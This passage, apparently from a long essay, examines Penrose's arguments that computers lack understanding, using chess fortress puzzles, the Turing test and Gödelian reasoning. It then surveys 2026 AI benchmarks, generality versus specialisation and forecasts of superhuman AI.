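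Engineers can improve such skills a great deal. In 1990 Penrose wrote that once people can state an insight as rules, a robot can follow them faster and more accurately than people can. In Geneva he described the same process in chess, where a program loses because it lacks some piece of understanding, someone works out what it lacked and adds it, and the program doesn't make that mistake again. People can repeat this as often as they like, but in his view the machine gains only an ability each time, not the understanding that people used to find it.

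This account doesn't confine a computer to a few domains. Penrose wrote in 1990 that computers had achieved impressive human-like behaviour in "clearly delineated fields" such as chess. That was a fair description of AI at the time, and he didn't say that the number of such fields was limited. If people kept supplying insights, a computer could overtake them in one field after another without understanding any of those fields.

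Penrose doesn't rule out non-computational superhuman minds. In Kam Patel's 1995 interview *The ascendancy of man*, he said that a non-human and perhaps non-biological device could be "genuinely intelligent" if it worked by the right physics rather than by computation. He also refused to call humans "superior" to computers, which he agreed can do many things people can't. His argument gives no reason to think human brains make the best possible use of the physics he has in mind, so a device that used it better might surpass us.

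Penrose said in Geneva that AI would become a worry if someone built such a device. According to the introduction to the Milan debate, he sees no danger that machines based on computation will take over the world. But their lack of understanding doesn't make them safe. Deep Blue, by his account, understood nothing and still beat the world chess champion. To show that computers are no threat, he would have to show that a lack of understanding makes them fail at tasks that matter. His chess positions are meant to show that it makes them fail at something.

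### The pawn-barrier positions

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a chess position in which White has a much weaker army, but a wall of pawns keeps Black's pieces out. White can draw by moving the king around behind it. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its day, captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game. A 2001 review of the book in *Plus* explains that the machine could only calculate long sequences of moves and had no concept of a barrier. The position came from a set by William Hartston and David Norwood, who designed some problems to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. Penrose reported in 1996 that the set separated humans from computers almost completely.

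In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a more extreme chess position. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. But Black can move only the bishops, which are all on dark squares and so can never check a king that stays on light squares. White draws easily by moving the king and not capturing the rooks. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the chess program Fritz 13 rated Black ahead by the equivalent of 31.72 pawns, and that another program, Houdini, rated Black ahead by 24.91.

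These ratings were badly wrong, but Friedel (2017) writes in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* that chess programs defend White's side perfectly even while rating it as hopeless. In an explanation that Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes, Penrose agrees that Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew, but maintains that they didn't understand the position. In Geneva he had said that Fritz made "a stupid mistake" and lost from a position he had made up, presumably a different one.

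Programmers on the forum TalkChess weren't impressed by the puzzle. In the thread *Penrose Puzzle*, one explains that engines are built to beat other engines, and that a simple check of which piece blocks which would show that only the bishops can ever move. That leaves three bishops against a king, which a computer can solve completely in about a tenth of a second. Another poster guesses that adding such a check would make an engine weaker overall. The wrong rating therefore reflects how the programmers chose to use computing time, and is weak evidence about what a computer can work out.

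Friedel offers a better test, a 1992 chess study in which White must give up a bishop to lock the position. In 2017 engines failed it, choosing the wrong plan and losing. But people can misjudge barriers too. One reader of Friedel's article brought up a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford in which the stronger side looks shut out but can win. Another reader compared it with a position where the barrier holds. A person would probably call both positions draws and a computer would call both wins, so each would be right about only one of them.

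Some programs have since done better. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a version of AlphaZero to play as a team. Most of the players earned an extra reward for reaching positions unlike those of their closest teammate, which gave the team a wider range of ideas to choose from. The team solved Penrose positions and beat the ordinary AlphaZero by 50 rating points, or about 57% of the points in a match. Some of the puzzle scores count a success if any player found the answer, which inflates the team's results, but a single player also did better than AlphaZero.

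The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to build a fortress with no way in. People can see at once why the fortress holds, and Leela, in effect, recognised it too. If one program can recognise a barrier that another misses, the ability is unlikely to depend on non-computable physics. Penrose could still say that Leela doesn't understand the position, but then the failures of Fritz and Deep Thought aren't evidence for his view, because a program without understanding can avoid such failures.

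### Predictions about conversation

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Penrose guessed in 1990 that no computer of the present kind would properly pass it, by which he meant survive extensive questioning, "at least not in the foreseeable future". His second book includes a dialogue in which a robot discusses Gödel's theorem with its maker. He wrote in 1996 that he didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could really talk in such an "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding" way, and that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers.

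Penrose was wrong about fluent conversation. Chatbots can now discuss Gödel's theorem. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human-like persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, the figure was 36%. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes.

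This doesn't settle Penrose's guess about a proper pass, because five minutes of questioning is hardly extensive. An expert with several hours might do much better. But his claim that questioning will eventually expose the computer has no time limit, so no test could refute it. An interrogator might also spot the machine because it knows too much or never gets tired, which wouldn't show that it lacks understanding.

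The success of chatbots is more awkward for Penrose than for Searle, who accepts that a computer could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. Penrose wrote in 1990 that, until there is a better theory of consciousness, passing the Turing test would be fairly strong evidence of understanding. He compared the interrogator to an astronomer estimating a distant star's mass indirectly. So as machines get better at conversation, he has to say either that their performance still isn't good enough or that behaviour is a worse guide to understanding than he thought.

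### The mathematics of late 2026

Recent results in mathematics are a better test of Penrose's expectations than conversation is, because it is much harder to get a faulty proof past a program that checks every step than to fool an interrogator with clever talk. Mathematics is also the area where Penrose thought his case was strongest.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A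 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude. Every linear transformation of three-dimensional space sends some line through the centre into itself, just as spinning a globe leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether something similar is always true in a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, and Claude's counterexample shows that it isn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

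Penrose hadn't expected any of this. He invented the robot in his dialogue, which is slightly better at mathematics than any human, to argue that computational AI could never produce such a thing. He also told Kam Patel that it was "simply wrong" to think that neural networks would develop something like human understanding if trained for long enough. A checked proof is strong evidence against these expectations because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the machine. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to trust the model that found the proof.

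Penrose could reply that people supplied the understanding, since the models learned from human mathematics. But students learn from it too, and people couldn't have supplied a counterexample that no one had found. The models can't be trying every possibility either. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, so a program needs some way to tell promising ideas from hopeless ones. In 1990 Penrose, using Mozart and the mathematician Henri Poincaré as examples, suggested that ideas may come from the unconscious mind but that assessing them takes conscious judgement. Either the models have conscious judgement, or good mathematics doesn't require it.

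Machine proofs in Lean, a widely used proof checker, do not test Penrose's Gödelian argument that people can recognise truths no machine could reach. Lean is a formal system, and when it accepts a proof it confirms that the theorem follows from the system's axioms. Penrose never denied that a computer could find such proofs in principle. His argument is about the system's Gödel sentence, which no such proof can establish.

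Goodstein's theorem, an example from his Geneva talk, shows why individual theorems can't decide this. It concerns sequences in which you write a number using powers of 2, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. You then write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. If you start from 4, or 2², the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. According to the theorem, every such sequence eventually comes down to zero. The number of steps from 4 to zero has more than 121 million digits, so no computer could confirm that the sequence reaches zero by running through it.

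People can understand why the sequence must come down, and Penrose took this as a sign that understanding goes beyond rules. Peano arithmetic can't prove the theorem, but stronger axioms about sets can, and a proof checker called Isabelle has verified a proof. Whenever people find a truth that one formal system can't prove, a computer can use a stronger system that proves it. So no single theorem, whether proved by a person or a machine, could settle whether people surpass every possible machine.

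Chalmers suggested that mathematicians find clear proofs by a process too complicated for anyone to verify. The new models make this easier to imagine because they work like that. But they occasionally make errors, so they aren't examples of the perfectly sound algorithm in his argument, and they don't show that human brains work the same way.

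## How broad and how uneven AI systems are in 2026

Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a single model that writes software, formalises proofs, designs electronics and controls robots. Such a model could not exist if every intelligence were bound to a single domain. But it is much better at some tasks than others, and single-purpose programs still beat it in some domains.

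### What one model can do

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes some of Fable 5.2's projects. An engineer at Anthropic asked it to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. For eight days, it directed more than 1,000 subagents, AI workers that each take on part of a job. The system boots on a laptop and has a login screen, a windowed interface and a network driver. With the circuit-board maker Diode, Fable 5.2 designed three devices, including a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and all three worked without electrical changes. Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, developed a method for predicting the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, which was accurate for 28 of 34 shells.

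Companies publicise their best results, so we can't learn much from such projects about how often a model fails. Benchmarks, which give many models the same set of tasks, are more informative. The table shows part of the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Task (benchmark) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
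| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Office work, marked against a rubric (AA-Briefcase) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| Office work, rated by comparison (AA-Briefcase) | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

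Percentages can be compared between models within a row, but not between rows. Fable 5.2 scored 89% for operating a computer and 51% for business workflows, which may only mean that the second test is harder. Over these seven measures, Fable 5.2 dominates GPT-6 Astra but not Gemini 4 Carbon, which does better at business workflows, or Anthropic's own cheaper model, Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 leads in only one row, which covers the same office work as the row above it. Fable 5.2 scores higher when the work is marked against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. When a judge compares finished pieces of work, Opus 5.5 is 15 rating points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notices the same pattern on another judged test and prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. So even for one kind of work, the ranking of two models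 from the same company can depend on how the work is marked.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Unlike these figures, ARC-AGI-3 compares the models with people, and it comes close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve all the games, and the human standard comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles.

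When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) also reports this contrast in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it can keep notes between requests but loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long. Switching to the adapted setup also raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, from 62.7% to 99.9%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump for an earlier OpenAI model, from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet considers settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them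 for the benchmark. That rule seems right to me for measuring learning, since nobody would test a person by erasing most of their memory between moves.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage without the extra help.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. The model is much less cost-efficient. Its best run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers for more than 1,000 completed games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize doesn't call the model an AGI.

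### Paid work and open-ended research

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3%, about twice the rate of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

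In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is an easy and reliable way to check the result, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a key. Deciding which experiment is worth doing is an open-ended task.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, the test came before Fable 5.2,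 and graders may favour the approach they took themselves. But the agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research questions within the same project, so a lack of subject knowledge can't easily explain the difference.

Other results fit the idea of a growing gap less well. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which human evaluators judge, rose sixteenfold in about a year. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment from the same group in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. A person had to step in once, because the agent had forgotten where it kept some login details. Building an app and completing a freelance project are messy tasks, but both start from a fairly clear description of what the client wants. The weakness may be greatest where the agent has to decide for itself what is wanted.

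The way models are trained is a plausible reason for their unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easy when a program can tell success from failure, as it can with code or formal proofs, and hard when an expert has to read every attempt. If this is the cause, the unevenness depends more on the kind of feedback available than on subject matter. Within statistics, for example, a model could be excellent at calculation and poor at choosing what to measure. That is still specialisation, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between domains that critics of general intelligence usually have in mind.

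### Generalists against specialists

The claim that specialized systems will always beat general ones can be checked wherever both kinds exist. In Olympiad mathematics it held for about a year. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra mathematical material, so the comparison is imperfect. General models have since progressed to research problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics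 problems.

Specialized programs are still far better at chess than language models. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between language models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, put its rating at around 1,200. The chess program Stockfish is rated around 3,600. At that gap, the weaker player should expect to score about one point in every million games. Newer language models presumably play better, but companies have little reason to train one to match Stockfish, which anybody can download.

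A transformer, the design behind most language models, can also learn to play chess well. In 2024 DeepMind trained one on chess positions alone, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without searching ahead. One method of learning can therefore produce a good chess player and a good conversationalist, even if no single trained network is the best at both.

A general AI system can also win at chess by running Stockfish. This shows what the system can get done, just as a surveyor with a good instrument can measure a field accurately, but it doesn't show that one network can hold every skill. The system still needs some judgement of its own to tell when a tool is unreliable, as Stockfish is when it misjudges a fortress.

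Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example is protein structure. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because of training and design choices made for that one task. A language model has no obvious way to match it by reasoning in words, but it can run AlphaFold or write specialist software. For example, Mythos 5.2, a generalist, produced a specialist method for virus shells.

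Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, recently scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests how well an AI can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6%. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that it improved even at tasks it had never explicitly trained on. At least one specialist system may still be ahead, and controlling a simulated robot is easier than controlling a real one. But LeCun and his co-authors had argued that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, and a single underlying model is now fairly good at both kinds of work.

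Specialized systems can also catch up with general models using few resources once a task is well defined. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, an open-source system that runs offline, scored 72.56%. That is close to the best general models' scores on the standard setup, although the test sets may not be equally hard.

### When training on one task helps another

Training an AI system on a wider range of tasks may or may not make it worse at some of them, depending on how the tasks affect each other in training. Learning one task can improve performance at another, which is called positive transfer, or reduce it, which is called negative transfer.

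Both can happen in a simple case. Suppose a company wants to predict delivery times in two towns, where the true averages are 30 and 32 minutes, and it has records of only a few deliveries in each. An estimate from one town's own records has an expected squared error of 4. If the company pools the records and uses one estimate for both towns, that estimate averages 31 minutes, which is off by one minute in each town. But it uses twice as much data, so random variation contributes 2 instead of 4. The expected squared error is then 1² + 2 = 3, so pooling helps. If the true averages were 30 and 36, pooling would give 3² + 2 = 11, much worse than separate estimates.

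With ten times as many records, separate estimates would become the better choice in the first case, with an error of 0.4 compared with 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for pooling. The company could avoid the loss by estimating what the towns have in common and adding a correction for each town. A neural network can do something similar if it is large enough to store the corrections.

The robotics project Open X-Embodiment found much the same thing in 2023, when it trained models on combined data from 22 kinds of robot. A small shared model succeeded about 50% more often than a laboratory's own method when the laboratory had little data. When the laboratory had plenty, the small model didn't beat a specialist model, but a much larger shared model did. This supports the claim that tasks compete for capacity in a network, and suggests that a bigger network can reduce that competition.

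Transfer between distant skills is less dependable. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't carry the gains over to other domains. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning tended to preserve or improve its other skills, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them. Chess lessons don't seem to make children better at algebra either, so failing to transfer gains between distant skills doesn't distinguish machines from people.

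Both sides can point to an increasingly common design called mixture of experts, in which some layers of the network contain many small subnetworks, the "experts". For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few that score highest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of such designs as an admission that uniform, fully shared networks don't work best, and think the models get their breadth from specialised parts.

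But the experts often don't specialise by subject. The French company Mistral found no obvious pattern by topic in which experts its Mixtral model used for biology, philosophy and other subjects. The choice depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. Other models show more division by subject. In either case, the router and the experts learn together, and all tokens also pass through shared layers. The design is good evidence that specialised parts save computation, but a system made of such parts can still be general, as the debate about modules in the human mind also showed.

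### A common factor in benchmark scores

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the scores yielded a general factor much like g in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had picked up in training.

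Later work also found a large common factor, and sometimes more than one factor. Alex Kipnis and colleagues, in a paper presented in 2025, used data from more than 5,000 models and found that one factor closely tracked their total scores on six benchmarks. The same year, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a second pattern alongside general capability. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to be good at agentic tasks and comparatively weak at vision and mathematics.

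Differences in model size could easily produce a common factor in test scores. Suppose small models average 40 on each of two tests and large models average 80. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10. In a sample with equal numbers of both, size contributes a variance of 20² = 400 to each test, and everything else contributes 100. The correlation between the tests is therefore 400/500, or 0.8, even though neither skill helps with the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

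Shared training data can have a similar effect. Most developers train on much the same web pages, books and code, and a developer who collects more data usually collects more about everything. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so five thousand models may provide much less independent evidence than five thousand people would.

Comparing models of similar strength removes some of the effect of scale. Across the five models in Anthropic's full table, which also includes Fable 5.1, scores for coding and scientific research correlate at 0.94, while scores for scientific research and operating a computer correlate at 0.18. Five models are far too few for a factor analysis, and adding one more could change these correlations a lot. Still, the weak correlation is what we would expect if differences in scale had produced much of the common factor in larger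 samples.

The factor can still be useful. If more computing and data improve many skills at once, for whatever reason, a developer gets breadth without having to work on each skill separately. But the points above make us less confident that a model that has improved on the tested skills will also have improved on an untested one, especially one with little training data.

### Scoring models against an educated adult

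In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure generality directly, using the ten abilities described earlier. They took the list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

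They describe some features of current AI as workarounds for such gaps. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can work from a very long record instead, which costs more and works less well over weeks or months. The large difference between the two setups for ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such workarounds can achieve.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an average can hide a serious weakness. A model with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Fares Fourati proposed a compromise that penalises uneven profiles less harshly, and GPT-5 scored about 24% on his measure. None of these formulas is uniquely correct, for the reasons Chilson and Schwitzgebel give against putting minds on a single scale, so the ten separate scores are more useful than any total.

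The list itself is also open to question, because psychologists grouped these abilities by how test scores vary between people, and machine abilities may divide along different lines. Goldfeder and colleagues object to any checklist of fixed skills, because the number of possible skills has no limit. But their own measure, speed of learning, also requires choosing tasks, and engineers can at least use a list of ten abilities to see which ones are missing. The test's main practical weakness is that it doesn't measure whether a model can finish a job. The Remote Labor Index does, and when it appeared that month, no agent could do more than a few percent of the projects.

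### Whether human-level general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI has already reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their case. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases, such as humans, and clear failures, such as pocket calculators. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that by the same standard, language models that converse like people and perform at expert level in many subjects are generally intelligent.

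Other philosophers objected to the article on the same site. Maudlin argued that behaviour isn't enough, because a large enough lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. When we see a person behave intelligently, we also know that they have a brain like ours. He compared this to recognising fruit in a grocer's shop, where a glance is enough until you learn that somebody has been making convincing fakes. He is right that the origin of behaviour can be relevant evidence. But a table can only contain answers that somebody put there, and models now solve games they have never seen and mathematical problems nobody had solved, so they aren't looking up the answers.

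Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had already replied to this sort of objection that an oracle which only answered questions could still be intelligent. Conner thought this reply needed much more detail and argument. He seems to have a point, since many cognitive tasks involve choosing a worthwhile goal. The agents in the research experiment were bad at something close to this.

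Daniel Story found a tension in how Chen and colleagues define general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics mention physical skills, Chen and colleagues say that requiring such skills is a human-centred bias. They could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to explain where cognition stops, because catching a ball or threading a needle takes a lot of cognition.

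The definition is also unclear about which humans the machine has to match. If it has to match the person best suited to each task, Fable 5.2 falls well short, because it fails on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But no single freelancer could do most of them either. An architect would probably fail at the animation and the game design, and few people could do 41% of the set to a professional standard. A 2026 model may therefore already be broader than almost any individual at computer work, even though in most of these fields a client with a difficult project would still do better to hire a specialist.

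## What the dispute changes in forecasts of superhuman AI

Anyone forecasting "superhuman AI" has to specify whether the machine must surpass people in most domains or in all of them, because that choice can change the forecast from nearly certain to very unlikely.

### Most domains or all of them

Suppose a forecaster divides intellectual work into 50 domains and thinks machines have a 90% chance of surpassing the best humans in each one by a certain year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines surpass the best humans in all 50 domains is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but the chance that they do so in at least 40 is about 99%. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, machines surpass the best humans in every domain or in none, so both chances are 90%.

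Real domains are probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be an 80% chance that AI research goes well, giving machines a 99% chance in each domain, and a 20% chance that it goes badly, giving them a 54% chance. The overall chance in each domain is still 90%. This is the "partly linked" case in the table. The table also includes a target of 48 domains, which is one way to read Bostrom's "virtually all".

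| How the domains move | All 50 | At least 48 | At least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 11% | 99% |
| Partly linked | 48% | 79% | 80% |
| Perfectly together | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The forecast date for machines to lead in every domain also depends on how the domains are linked. Suppose there are about 50 domains, and the chance that people still lead in any given one halves every two years. If machines overtake people in every domain at once, they have an even chance of leading everywhere when that figure falls to 50%. If the domains are independent, it has to fall to about 1.4%, which takes about another ten years. Two forecasters who agree about each domain could therefore differ by ten years on when machines will lead in all of them.

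The common factor in benchmark scores is some evidence that machine abilities are linked. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for similar evidence in ordinary work. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text tasks based on a US government list. Models improved gradually across many kinds of task at once (a "rising tide"), rather than suddenly mastering a few kinds at a time ("crashing waves"). On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate on most text tasks will be 88–97% by 2030.

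But Mertens and colleagues counted work of minimally sufficient quality as success, a much lower standard than beating the best human, and they studied only tasks that a language model could attempt. Their results suggest that competence at different kinds of ordinary text work rises together, but a forecast about all 50 domains depends on the hardest ones.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

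Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave an even chance by 2116.

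Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because survey respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about the most difficult cases.

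AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year when it would reach a given probability. Both dates had moved a long way since a survey one year earlier, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, although in early 2026 the survey was still the most recent large one of its kind. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes newer forecasts from a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. In April and May 2026 the panel answered questions about AGI by 2040 and a scenario of "rapid AI progress". The survey asked different questions, so a difference between the panel's forecasts and the survey's date of 2047 wouldn't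 necessarily mean that anyone had changed their mind.

Recent forecasting errors suggest that 2047 is too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, predicting 18 months of progress accurately doesn't show that someone can predict when machines will master the last of 50 domains.

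### What current forecasts count as superhuman

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, mostly avoids the term AGI and defines more precise milestones. The table lists the main milestones in the group's December 2025 model.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human programmers on a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate AI research completely, making human researchers obsolete |
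| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Do at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

For TED-AI, "virtually all" means that the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It doesn't have to be able to do the other 5%, or any work that people have to do in person. It also only has to match the experts, so despite its name, it doesn't have to dominate humans in the sense defined earlier.

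The ASI standard is far stricter. In chess, for example, the median person with professional training might reach a rating of 2,000, while the best human is rated about 2,850. If rating points are the right measure, a superintelligence would need a rating of about 4,550. Stockfish, rated around 3,600, would fall well short, even though no human has a real chance of beating it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, but these descriptions aren't equivalent. A company could automate its accounts department with software only as good as its ordinary accountants.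 A machine could also outperform the best experts at 95% of jobs while the other 5% still needed people.

Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

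METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear scoring criteria, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026), a Japanese news report. It is therefore weaker evidence about open-ended work, where recent agents have done much worse. The same report says Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. This description is about power and doesn't specify how many domains the system must master.

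Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The word "superintelligent" alone could refer to a SAR, a TED-AI or an ASI, so these experts don't necessarily agree with the AI Futures Project even if they give the same date.

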